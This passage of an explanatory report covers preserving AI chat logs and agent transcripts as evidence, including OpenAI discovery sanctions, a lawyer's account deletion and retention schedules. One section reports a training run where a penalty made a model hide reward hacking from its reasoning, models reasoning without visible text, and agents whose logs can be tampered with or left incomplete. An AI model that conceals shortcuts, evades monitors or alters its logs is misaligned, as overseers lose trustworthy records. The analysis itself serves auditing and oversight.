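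The plaintiffs want Judge Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of logs, to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. For deletions after May 2025, they can also use Rule 37(b), which lets a judge penalise a party for disobeying a court order without first finding that it intended to deprive the other side of the information.

OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the conduct at issue routine in heavily contested cases.

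The sample matters because OpenAI is using it in court. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October brief in which the company reported that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats. At that rate, the replaced chats would have contained about two more, so their loss matters to the count only if they were unusual. The publishers argue that they were, saying the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles live, the kind most likely to repeat them.

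The sanctions motion still appeared to be undecided in mid-November. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that by then both sides had asked Stein to rule without a trial on whether the training was lawful, and Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

### How much privacy counted

Both judges took users' privacy into account, but in the preservation and production disputes it affected the terms of the order more than the outcome. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the three protections that satisfied Stein: the limit of 20 million chats, the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order that restricted the use of evidence in the case. Given these protections, he held that Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance.

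Stein also rejected OpenAI's comparison with a wiretap case. He considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

This reasoning would be less convincing for a benefits agent. A household that needs food assistance has little choice about disclosing its income, and a cousin whose wages appear in an overly broad search has disclosed nothing to the agency. A judge could still order the office to produce the transcript, but would have better grounds for requiring it to redact the cousin's name and the children's details first.

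### A lawyer deletes his account

In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, Alabama lawyer Gregory Harp filed a brief in November 2025 containing four invented quotations attributed to real court decisions. At a hearing on 20 April 2026, he denied that ChatGPT had written any of the brief and offered to look for a log of his chats. The judge ordered him to produce his ChatGPT history the same day.

Three days later, Harp deleted the account. He also asked for a refund for the rest of the month ($5.27), which ended his access immediately. He then told the court that the account "has been deleted" and that he had tried to recover it, without mentioning that he had deleted it himself. The court worked out the sequence from OpenAI's e-mails to him.

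The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Order* (2026) found bad faith and presumed that the missing chats would have shown ChatGPT inventing the quotations. It disqualified Harp from the case, publicly reprimanded him and referred him to the state bar. According to Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs*, he was also suspended from practising in the district for six months and had to notify his clients. The judge stressed that the penalties were not for using AI.

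The judge wasn't sure that Rule 37(e) applied, because it refers to depriving another *party* of information and Harp had deprived the court. He relied instead on the court's inherent power to punish bad faith, and added that the presumption would be justified under either. The choice between them could matter in other cases. *Amended Rule 37(e)* explains that the rule's drafters meant to stop judges from using inherent power to avoid its requirements, so an agency accused of losing an opponent's evidence should normally get the protection of all five questions.

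*Miller* is a poor guide to ordinary cases because it involved a deliberate deletion within three days of an explicit order. The judge held only that the duty to preserve existed "at a minimum" once he had ordered Harp to produce the chats. The case would have been harder to decide if Harp had closed the account in December, before anybody questioned the brief.

### Privilege and experts' prompts

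A party can't delete a chat just because it expects the chat to be privileged. Privilege determines whether the other side may read the chat, and a judge can't decide that if the chat no longer exists.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), federal agents searching a defendant's computer found questions he had asked Claude about his legal position. He claimed he had planned to share them with his lawyer. The judge found that Claude is not a lawyer, and considered the chats neither confidential nor meant to get legal advice from counsel. Prosecutors could use the chats at trial.

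*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* argues that the judge was wrong to reject the claims so broadly. Courts already protect some conversations with non-lawyers, such as interpreters, when a client needs their help to get legal help. A separate rule protects material that parties or their lawyers prepare for litigation. The essay makes a good case that some chats should qualify for protection, but litigants can't count on other judges to agree.

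Courts have given more protection to lawyers' own prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California judge protected prompts that lawyers had written to test ChatGPT for their case, because the wording revealed their legal thinking. In the New York litigation, an employee spreadsheet of prompts was not protected because it contained no legal advice and showed no sign of a lawyer's involvement.

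Experts may have to disclose their prompts too. Kilpatrick mentions a report that a federal court required a party to produce the prompts behind an expert's AI-assisted work. If a benefits office hires an expert who uses another AI model to reconstruct its agent's mistake, the office should assume the household could ask for the expert's prompts, and should tell the expert to save them from the start.

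If the household plans to sue, it also has a duty to keep any conversation in which it asked a chatbot about the suspension. If it deletes an admission about undeclared earnings, it could face the same sanctions it hopes to seek against the office.

### Chats are not agents' logs

All these rulings concern chats in which a person typed something. None decides whether a party must keep an agent's tool calls, its reasoning trace or the notes it carries between runs. The ChatExplorer dispute comes closest, because that tool reached OpenAI's models through the same kind of programming interface that agents use, but the court decided that dispute on relevance.

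The basic rules almost certainly apply to agent transcripts. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that the federal rules cover "data or data compilations" in any medium from which someone can obtain information, with no exception for what a machine wrote. A wage query fits that description at least as well as a conversation does. Judges have not yet decided what counts as a reasonable step to preserve data when a single run leaves copies with four organisations, or whether an agency controls a trace that its provider won't show it.

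The office can't read the encrypted copy of the trace, but the provider's server can decrypt it, and a court might order the provider to do so. The office might still argue that nobody can obtain information from the copy. Keeping the file costs almost nothing, though, and deleting it after a threat to sue would be hard to explain.

### After the household threatens to sue

Suppose the household writes to the benefits office on 20 March, saying that it will sue in federal court because the wages belong to a cousin. (A state court would apply its own rules on lost evidence.) The office should hold at least the following:

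| Material | What it could show | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Wage query, its answer and the command to suspend payment | Whose earnings the agent found and what it did next | The office |
| The letter and any unsent drafts | Whether the stated reason changed | The office |
| Standing instructions, settings and model version in force on 1 March | Whether the office had allowed loose name matches | The office and its contractor, before the next update overwrites them |
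| Summary and encrypted copy of the reasoning trace | How the agent treated the two names | The office |
| The provider's copy of the run | Anything missing from the office's log | The provider, at the office's request |
| Entries in the wage database and payment system | Independent proof of the query and the suspension | Whoever runs each system, at the office's request |

The instructions are easy to overlook because they aren't in the household's file and people don't think of editing them as deletion. If the office corrects the loose search in April and saves over the old version, it destroys the best evidence of the fault. It should save the old text before making the correction.

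If the office loses a record, the consequences depend on what else survives. The office would probably face no penalty for losing its copy of the wage query if the wage database still had a matching entry. Losing the old instructions could be more serious, because the household might need them to prove that the error came from a policy. If the office had forgotten to save them, a judge could stop it from arguing that the search had been strict. The judge would need evidence that someone had meant to get rid of the instructions before presuming that they were damaging.

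### Who has to stop the provider's deletion

The office has to ask the provider to preserve its copies, because the office is the party facing the lawsuit. Its lawyers should identify what the provider holds and check that somebody has acted on the request. If a contractor manages the account, the office should instruct the contractor, but it can't transfer its own duty to preserve. If the provider deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, its copy of a run on 1 March would disappear on 31 March, 11 days after the household's letter.

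Under the federal rules, a party must produce material in its "possession, custody, or control". Control can include a legal right or practical ability to get the material from another company, so an office whose contract lets it export logs or suspend deletion probably controls the provider's copy. *Subject to Inquiry* cautions that courts may treat a customer that only licenses an AI tool as further removed from the data than OpenAI is from its own.

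The office shouldn't treat the provider's holding the log as a reason not to preserve it. News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI told the court it does not have possession, custody or control of its enterprise customers' ChatGPT logs. If a benefits office made the same claim about a log held by its provider, each could say the other was responsible until the log was deleted. The office can avoid this by sending the provider a written preservation request on the day someone threatens to sue. If the provider refuses, the refusal is at least evidence that the office took reasonable steps.

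The household's lawyer can also write to the provider and later subpoena it. But the lawyer may not know which company supplied the model, and the provider may have no duty to a stranger until the subpoena arrives. Demanding that the office make the request and confirm the date would be more effective.

Zero data retention leaves no transcripts for a litigant to request. Choosing that setting before any dispute arises does not breach the duty to preserve evidence, but switching to it after receiving a preservation letter could.

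### Why this doesn't mean keeping everything

The law doesn't require organisations to keep every transcript indefinitely, though some may do so because they fear sanctions. Discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence, is limited to what is relevant and *proportional* to the needs of the case, meaning that the burden must be reasonable given the stakes and how much the material would help. The committee notes on Rule 37(e) take a similar approach to preservation because there is too much electronic information for anyone to save all of it.

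The OpenAI case partly supports this view. Wang first refused a blanket order, and the broad order she later issued stopped applying to new chats after a few months. The publishers say OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of conversations, which would make the 20 million in the sample at most about 0.2% of the total. But proportionality doesn't guarantee the lightest possible burden. Stein noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome option, and Wang later ordered 88 million more logs.

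For one household's claim, a proportionate hold would cover one run, the shared instructions and a few entries in other systems. The office can continue deleting transcripts of unrelated renewals on schedule. A claim that the same loose search harmed hundreds of households would justify a larger hold. The office might then keep the wage queries and answers from every run in the period. It would keep full transcripts only for runs where the returned name differed from the claimant's, plus a random sample of the rest to check whether the filter had missed anything.

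The office would be safer telling the household's lawyer about this plan before deleting anything. If the lawyer agrees, the household will find it difficult to complain later about what the office discarded. If the lawyer does not agree, a judge can decide while the transcripts still exist.

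## How far reasoning traces and logs can be trusted as evidence

Suppose the household's lawyer obtains the whole transcript of the 1 March renewal. The lawyer will want to use the action log to prove what happened and the reasoning trace to prove why. Either could be wrong, and their errors tend to differ.

### What a trace can leave out

A language model produces its reasoning trace the same way it produces its answers, a word or part of a word at a time. Writing out the steps usually helps it with hard problems. But the model also does a lot of computation for each word that doesn't appear in the text, and the trace can leave out things that influenced the decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that traces give an incomplete account of what led to an answer.

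In the renewal, the model might compare the wage figure with the income limit in its trace and never mention that the database returned a different first name. An investigator couldn't tell whether the model had missed the difference or had accepted it because the standing instructions allowed approximate matches. The reason recorded in a trace can also be wrong. If the recorded reason is that the dates of birth matched, but the model would have accepted any record with the right surname, the office may spend weeks looking for a fault in the date field. It could check by rerunning the case with a date that doesn't match. If the agent still suspends the payment, its decision didn't depend on the dates matching.

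The office may have no readable trace, or only the provider's summary of one. The summary can also misrepresent an accurate trace. If it doesn't mention the cousin's name, the office can't find out whether the trace did. A retention rule can't fix this, because an agency can't keep text it never received. An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could save the full trace, but it still couldn't be sure that the trace reflected the decision.

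### A penalty that made traces less informative

In October 2026 Google described a training error that had made a model's reasoning traces less informative. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, known as *reward hacking*. In one small training run, Google had applied a penalty for these shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the mentions stayed roughly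 constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

Anyone who judged the model by its traces would have thought it was improving. The traces were still useful, because nearly two thirds of the shortcuts appeared in them even at the end of training. Traces that showed no shortcut lost the most value as evidence. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 20 of every 100 tasks and never reports one it didn't take. Among traces that show no shortcut, about one in 37 would conceal one at the start of training, and about one in 12 by the end.

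These figures come from one small run that was not part of any production model, so they can't be used to estimate how often a benefits agent's traces omit something.

Fear of disclosure could have a similar effect, though this is an inference and not a finding of Google's. The people who build and run an agent have careers to protect, even if the agent doesn't. A provider whose customers complained about embarrassing traces might train its next model to write blander ones. An agency might add a standing instruction that the agent not discuss certain subjects in its reasoning. The decisions could stay the same while the traces became less useful. A provider that trains its model this way affects every customer's traces, whereas an official who logs out of a chatbot to avoid a records request affects one conversation.

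Whether such an instruction would work depends on how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this ability ("chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace). Cheng points to an exception, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was very good at controlling its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. An agency therefore can't assume that the provider knows how far to trust a new model's traces.

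### Models that need to write less

Traces may also become less informative without anyone trying to hide anything. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, and the accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. One of these properties is the need to reason in visible text. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers had already raised the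 concern about Astra in September.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written text when the base model, before further training, is better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's internal design also improve this ability. They also found that later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows, so OpenAI's reassuring result from March may not last. The team calls its measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to better reasoning without written text, and wants all the leading developers to publish their figures.

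Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals, so this is a side effect of ordinary progress. A benefits office could upgrade its model without changing its logging settings and find that the new traces contain less.

The renewal's trace is especially hard to rely on as evidence because the task is so easy. A person can compare two names and check a wage against a limit in a few seconds, and models could probably do this without written reasoning long before Astra. A trace is likely to be most informative when the model needs the text to reach an answer. The model doesn't need it for most renewals, so the text may have had little effect on the result.

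### Who can change the log

Action logs avoid most of these problems because whether a wage query reached the database is a matter of fact. But the agent's own software often writes the log, so anyone who gains control of that software may be able to change the log.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems such as Linux. The Linux kernel, the core of the system, can stop ordinary programs from altering the logs. It can also make a file append-only, so that programs can add entries but not change old ones. Most of the agents the paper covers write to a simple log file without this protection. The agent's tools and add-ons run with much the same permissions as the part that keeps the log, so a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite the log.

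The researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents. They installed each in a virtual machine and restored it to a clean state before every attack. The attack on the log files succeeded against three of the four, including IronClaw, whose developers had made security a priority in its design. The attacker needed no access to the computer, only the ability to exchange messages with the agent.

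Pirch and colleagues used a separate monitor attached to the operating system's kernel, rather than the agents' own accounts, to find out whether an attack had worked. They did this because an agent might later undo the effects of its actions. An auditor has the same reason to look at evidence outside the agent's log.

The tests covered agents that people run on their own computers and extend with other people's add-ons. A benefits agency would more likely buy a managed product with tighter controls. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the result shows that tampering is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Still, a benefits agent reads documents from strangers, and someone could attempt tampering by hiding instructions in a payslip. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the core software running the agent should be able to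 write to the log, and that the log should be append-only or stored so that any tampering is visible.

### An approval in the chat that the server never granted

Even an intact log can mislead people about what it proves. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check, so the paper narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The firm's policy requires a *grant* for each of these emails, which is a permission that names the recipient and the exact file and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent.

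Three systems keep relevant records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs the grants it issues, and a mail gateway logs every delivery.

| E-mail | Surviving evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, to an outside recipient | All three logs agree on the recipient and the file, and the server logged the approval three seconds before the agent sent it | Met the policy |
| 6 March, to a press address | The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat, and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log holds no grant | Broke the policy |
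| One whose grant is missing | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | Nobody can tell |
| One missing from the agent's log | The gateway shows four e-mails where the agent's signed log shows three | Nobody can tell, because a person may have used the same account |

The e-mail of 6 March is enough to disprove the firm's claim. The chat entry proves only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, though someone who read only the chat would have counted the e-mail as approved. A draft internet standard that Zhao and colleagues cite likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". None of the logs can show whether the user understood what the agent was about to send, and the missing grant doesn't prove that the user objected.

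The finding depends on the server's log being complete, so a missing approval is evidence of a breach only if the log that should contain it still exists. Suppose the benefits office requires a caseworker to approve each suspension, and keeps the agent's log for three years but the authorization server's log for only 90 days. After 90 days, nobody can use the server's log to show that an approval was missing or to prove that one was real. The only remaining evidence of approval is the agent's own log.

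### Why a signed log may still be incomplete

Vendors often offer signed logs as protection against tampering. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone outside the organisation holds a copy of a recent fingerprint, later edits to the earlier entries can be detected. But neither a signature nor a hash chain can reveal an action that nobody logged.

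Zhao and colleagues prove this with a short argument. March could have gone two ways. In the first, the agent sent two e-mails, both with grants. In the second, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases and every signature is valid, so any method that reads only this log must give the same answer in both. Answering that every e-mail had a grant would be wrong in the second case, and answering that one didn't would be wrong in the first. The only safe answer is that this log isn't enough to tell whether every e-mail had a grant.

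Some researchers conclude that an auditor must check whether the log includes every action by comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write. They cite an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

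The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that neither the agent nor the team running it can control that record. Zhao and colleagues also constructed their example for teaching and didn't test the method on a working agent, so it's unclear how well the method would work in a real office, where some actions might bypass the gateway. The argument about signed logs doesn't depend on how well the method works in practice.

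The benefits office can check its agent's log more easily than most agencies could, because the agent acts on systems that already keep their own records. If the payment system shows 5,000 suspensions in a month and the agent's log shows 4,990, the ten missing cases need to be explained. The office should also look for suspensions that appear only in the agent's log, since they may never have taken effect. If another department runs the wage database, that database's log is even more convincing, because a household that distrusts the benefits office may also distrust its payment records. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the independent record hold only the fields the check requires, which limits the loss of privacy.

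### Unreliable traces and self-serving memos

An agency could use these weaknesses to argue for deleting traces altogether. A trace that gives the wrong reason can lead an investigator to look for the wrong fault. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A court could also read too much into a trace. If the model wrote that the household might be hiding income and then rejected the idea, a lawyer could quote the suspicion as though the agency had acted on it.

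Agencies keep plenty of unreliable documents, so unreliability is a poor reason to destroy a reasoning trace. For example, a caseworker who writes a memo after a complaint has an obvious reason to leave out a mistake. Records laws still apply to the memo, and investigators compare it with whatever other evidence they have.

A trace is harder to check than a caseworker's memo. A lawyer can question the caseworker under oath. A reader can usually guess how a memo is biased, but it is much harder to guess what a trace has left out. Asking the model afterwards only produces new text, which may be no more accurate than the trace. However, the agent wrote the trace before it stopped the payment, so the text can't have been tailored to the household's complaint.

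The presence of a detail in a trace is therefore better evidence than its absence. If the trace includes the cousin's first name, the household can show that the name was available to the agent before the suspension, whatever drove the decision. If the name is missing, the office can't conclude that the agent never had it, and should instead check what the wage database returned.

The same caution applies when an agency uses traces to clear itself. Suppose a household alleges that the agent treats foreign-born claimants more harshly, and the office produces a thousand traces that never mention anyone's place of birth. Those traces would be weak evidence of equal treatment. The office would do better to rerun a sample of the cases on the same model, changing only the place of birth, and count how many decisions change.

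## Retention schedules that treat each part of a transcript differently

The wage query, the reasoning trace and the provider's spare copy serve different purposes, so a single retention period for the whole transcript can be too short for some parts and too long for others. A benefits office that deletes whole transcripts after 30 days can destroy the proof that a suspension was wrong. If the office instead keeps them as long as the case file, it could hold a stranger's wage data for 16 years, from 2027 until 2043.

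Records schedules already divide other material this way. Washington's Department of Social and Health Services records some video meetings with clients who have disabilities. Under Washington State Archives' *Department of Social and Health Services Records Retention Schedule* (2024), staff transfer the information to the client's file, check it, and destroy the recording two weeks later, which gives clients time to ask for a copy. Washington State Archives' *Social Services Records Retention Schedule* (2023) sets a three-year retention period for denied applications for support services, because state law gives people three years to sue for personal injury. In both cases, the period depends on how long somebody might need the material.

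A schedule of this sort can satisfy both the duty to keep and the duty to delete, since the duty to keep sets the earliest deletion date and the duty to delete sets the latest. The office still needs separate rules for who may see a transcript and for pausing deletion when a lawsuit is likely.

### New Jersey's two models

The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025) asks agencies to rate each AI system by its effect on people. A system that decides applications for social or medical benefits gets a high rating. The guidelines then offer two ways to set retention periods.

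The simpler way applies one retention period to everything in the system. For a high rating, that period ends seven years after the agency retires or replaces the system. If the office ran its renewal agent from 2027 to 2037, it would keep the first transcript until 2044. New Jersey acknowledges that this can lead agencies to keep too much.

The other way gives each kind of record its own period. For a high-rated system, the examples include:

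| Material | Example period |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Seven years |
| Log files of system events, such as user access and database changes | Until the agency no longer needs them for operations or management control |
| Changes to the system, including significant rewriting of prompts | Seven years after the agency retires or replaces the system |
| Responses to breaches or harm | Seven years after the agency retires or replaces the system |
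| Records of deletion | Permanently |

An agent's tool calls could go in either of the first two rows. If the office treats the command that suspended payment as an output, it keeps the command for seven years, but it could delete the command next month if it treats it as a system event. This is a serious gap because the action log is usually better evidence of what happened than the reasoning trace.

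Washington State Archives' *State Government General Records Retention Schedule* (2024) has a similar gap, since agencies may destroy audit trails and intermediate files once they no longer need them. But it describes audit trails as records of how people use the agency's systems, kept to ensure security and appropriate use. The entry for intermediate files applies only where no more specific entry does. A command that stops a household's food benefits is a decision in that household's case, so it belongs with the case file.

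Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a vendor example published with a toolkit for governing AI agents, sets three years for audit entries and approvals and 90 days for session snapshots and technical traces. It keeps each version of the rules that limit an agent for the agent's lifetime plus three years. The policy has no entry for prompts or reasoning traces, so an office would again have to decide whether a wage query was an audit entry or a technical trace. Its legal citations are unreliable, since they give the Colorado AI Act the bill number of a 2021 insurance law.

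### Setting up the schedule

The office should divide each transcript into parts during the run. The agent's software can label every entry with the case number, the type of part and the version of the instructions in use. It should store parts with different retention periods separately, because New Jersey warns that database entries probably can't be managed individually and that a retention period will usually have to cover a whole database or a dated copy of it.

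The office then sets a period for each part, starting from the legal minimum. SNAP's three-year period normally runs from the month a record originates, but in OMB.report's copy of the rule, it runs from fiscal or administrative closure for fiscal records and accountable documents. eCFR's *Record retention and forms security* adds that the Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP federally, can ask in writing for a longer period for records of issued benefits. The command to suspend payment might fall under more than one of these rules, so the office should keep it until the latest date that applies.

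The office can decide how long to keep a reasoning trace separately from who may open it. Caseworkers mostly need the wage query, its answer and the letter, so the office could keep the trace for years but let only a few reviewers open it, and log each time they do. It can also decide separately what to disclose to outsiders. The household could see its own run, while a reporter could get only the standing instructions and anonymous counts.

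Each part of a transcript also needs a marker that stops automatic deletion. Washington State Archives forbids agencies from destroying records subject to reasonably anticipated litigation or an existing public records request. A reporter's request made the day before scheduled deletion therefore preserves the records it covers, even if the office later withholds them. An incident should also stop deletion. Washington keeps records of security incidents and privacy breaches for six years after the matter is resolved, and Microsoft's policy extends retention until a year after an investigation ends.

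Finally, the office records the deletion. Microsoft would keep that record for one year, which is too short for a benefits office, because an auditor looking at a three-year-old case couldn't tell scheduled deletion from loss. Washington requires keeping it for 50 years. The entry should give the run number, the part, the date, the rule that authorised the deletion and the person or system that did it. It shouldn't name the household, because the entry will probably outlast the case file.

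### What a stored digest can prove

A *digest* is a fingerprint of a whole file, of the same kind used in a hash chain. With the common SHA-256 method, it is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different digest.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes using digests to connect an agent's logs to the outcome of its work. When a task ends, software outside the agent's control uploads the log and signs a statement. The statement identifies the outcome, the model and the person responsible, and gives the log's location and digest. Years later, anyone with access can fetch the log, compute its digest again and compare it with the one in the statement. If they match, nobody has altered the log since the signing.

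A contractor could therefore hold the log while the benefits office keeps only the small signed statement. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, whose storage product appears in their examples. They describe a design but report no results from a working system, though the digest check itself is well established.

Like a signature, a matching digest doesn't show that the log was complete or true. The office also can't recover a deleted log from its digest. If the household had obtained its own copy, the digest could still prove that copy genuine. Otherwise, the office could show only that a log had existed.

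Kainan and Hershman argue that signed statements are especially useful when an organisation has to delete logs, because the information in the statement survives. But any details the statement leaves out are lost with the log. In one of their invented examples, a support agent refuses a refund. The statement gives the order number, the 14-day refund policy and the result, but without the log nobody could check which dates the agent had compared. A similar statement about the renewal might contain little more than the letter did.

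Digests also complicate part-by-part deletion. If one digest covers the whole run, removing a stranger's wages changes the file, and the office can no longer use the digest to prove that the rest is unaltered. The office can avoid this by keeping a separate digest for each part. If a deleted part was short, such as a wage figure, someone could recover it by computing digests for every plausible figure until one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random string to the part before computing the digest, and deleting the string along with the part.

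### The renewal, part by part

The periods in this table are illustrative. The federal column is for a case in which a federal agency ran the renewal, and the 120-day periods are based on households having 90 days to appeal.

| Part | Federal test | Washington test | Illustrative period | Who may read it | What would extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, settings and model version | Likely a record | Record | Until the last case file decided under that version expires | Anyone, except for security details | A lawsuit or incident involving that version |
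| Starting prompt, wage query, the answer the agent relied on, suspension command | Likely records | Records | While the case is active, plus three years | Caseworkers, auditors, the household | Appeal, lawsuit or audit |
| The log's copies of documents already in the case file | Probably not records if kept only for convenience | Duplicate records | 30 days after the office checks the main copies | Caseworkers, auditors | Suspected tampering |
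| Other people's wages that the agent retrieved but did not rely on | Unclear | Record | 120 days, then only a note that the search returned them | Quality-control staff | Appeal, or a suspected search fault |
| Reasoning trace, in whatever form the office holds it | Unclear, so treat as a record | Record | Benefits cut or stopped: as long as the case file. Otherwise: three years | Named reviewers; the household for its own run | Appeal, lawsuit or incident |
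| Letter | Record | Record | As long as the case file | Caseworkers, auditors, the household | Appeal, lawsuit or audit |
| Unsent drafts | Probably not records if nobody circulated them | Records | 120 days | Named reviewers | Any dispute over the stated reason |
| Approvals and access logs | Records once used officially, or earlier if the agency decides so | Records | Approvals: as long as the case file. Access logs: three years | Auditors, security staff | Incident or lawsuit |
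| Provider's copy | The agency may never have received it | Depends on the agency's contractual rights | 30 days, once the office has checked its own copy | Provider's staff, as the contract allows | Written preservation request |

The long retention period for an agent's instructions follows a rule in Washington State Archives' general schedule. Agencies must keep a system's technical design, including its operating instructions, until they no longer need that version and have moved or disposed of all the records in the system. Agents' instructions are short, so keeping every version takes almost no storage.

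An agency can safely delete the log's copies of documents only if it has the main copies. Washington's rule on duplicates excludes an agency's only copy of a record, even if another agency also holds it. If the office never saved the answer to its wage query outside the log, it can't treat the log's copy as a duplicate just because the wage database holds the same information.

Other people's wages are the hardest row in the schedule. The SNAP rule applies to "all Program records", and an unused search result may well be one. The office would need federal agreement before deleting these results after 120 days. Without it, the office could keep them for three years, with the names replaced by codes that very few people could reverse. But the Medicaid rule keeps the cousin's wages in the file, because the agent relied on them and they support the suspension.

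### The cost of storing and reading transcripts

New Jersey warns that storing prompts and outputs for a fixed time may be prohibitively expensive for large public systems. For text, the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose an agency's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and each run produces 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), at about four bytes a token:

10,000 × 200,000 × 4 bytes = 8 GB a day, or about 2.9 TB a year.

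The total is much larger if the software logs everything it sends to the model. An agent's software often resends the conversation so far with each call, so the same text appears again and again. With 50 calls per run and an average input of 100,000 tokens:

10,000 × 50 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 200 GB a day, or 73 TB a year.

That is 25 times as much, and most of it is repetition. The software could save each passage once and record which passages went into each call. Investigators could still reconstruct the model's input at every step.

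At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one year's text would cost about $58 a month in the smaller case and $1,460 in the larger. Storing seven years' text would cost about $410 and $10,200 a month. An office that handles 100,000 renewals a year, at 200,000 tokens each, would produce only 80 GB of text in that time. Backups, screen images and audio would add to these costs, but an agency with the budget to run 10,000 agents a day can afford to store their text.

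Reading the transcripts is far more expensive. A 200,000-token transcript is roughly 150,000 words of English, which would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. A single day's 10,000 runs would take 100,000 hours. Even for one household's request, an employee might spend more than a working day checking the run for other people's data before releasing it.

The office would therefore benefit more from good indexing than from shorter retention periods. Separate fields for names and decisions would let staff find suspicious cases without opening the rest. An AI model could do a first review of the full text, as in Anthropic's search, though the office would have to test how much it missed. Privacy and the cost of review can justify deleting transcripts early, but the cost of disks is a poor reason to do so.

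### Objections

Software can easily recognise a tool call, but it is worse at judging what a passage means, so it may misclassify some parts of a transcript. A trace from a renewal that changed nothing might contain the only sign that the agent had mixed up two people, and the table would let the office delete it after three years. Treating every doubtful part as high-impact would reduce this risk, but the office would keep more personal data.

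An analogy can also put material in the wrong category. Schwabe's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, a law firm's advice to Washington's ports, compares prompts to browsing history, as MRSC does. That comparison is reasonable for an employee's passing question, but applying it to a standing instruction that affects every household would be a bad mistake.

An agency that expected criticism could misclassify its traces as transitory so that it could delete them. King County's *Records Management Reminder* (2025) tells employees that they can destroy transitory records at any time without documenting it, so an agency there could leave no evidence of the deletion. A benefits agency should log the deletion of every part of a run, whatever its category.

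Outside approval also helps. In Washington, the committee that approves state agencies' schedules includes the State Archivist and representatives of the Attorney General, the State Auditor and the Office of Financial Management. New Jersey can authorise an agency to delete bulk data on a rolling basis for six months or a year at a time, and the agency must then renew that authority. But these officials approve categories and may never see what an agency files under them, so an auditor should also compare a random sample of runs with their labels.

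New Jersey acknowledges that separate retention periods may be cumbersome to administer. An agent's software can do most of the filing, so the work falls mainly on the people who set it up and update it whenever the agent gets a new tool. It may be unclear whose job that is. Jones Walker observes that a single use of AI can involve privacy, records, compliance, security, IT and legal staff. New Jersey addresses this with a governing board that represents all of these groups. A small office could simplify the schedule to three categories: case evidence, shared instructions and temporary copies. This would be less precise, but staff would be more likely to apply it correctly.

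A retention schedule doesn't help with material that the office never receives from the AI provider. The University of Washington tells staff that AI platforms are not record-keeping repositories and that staff must save elsewhere anything they need to retain.

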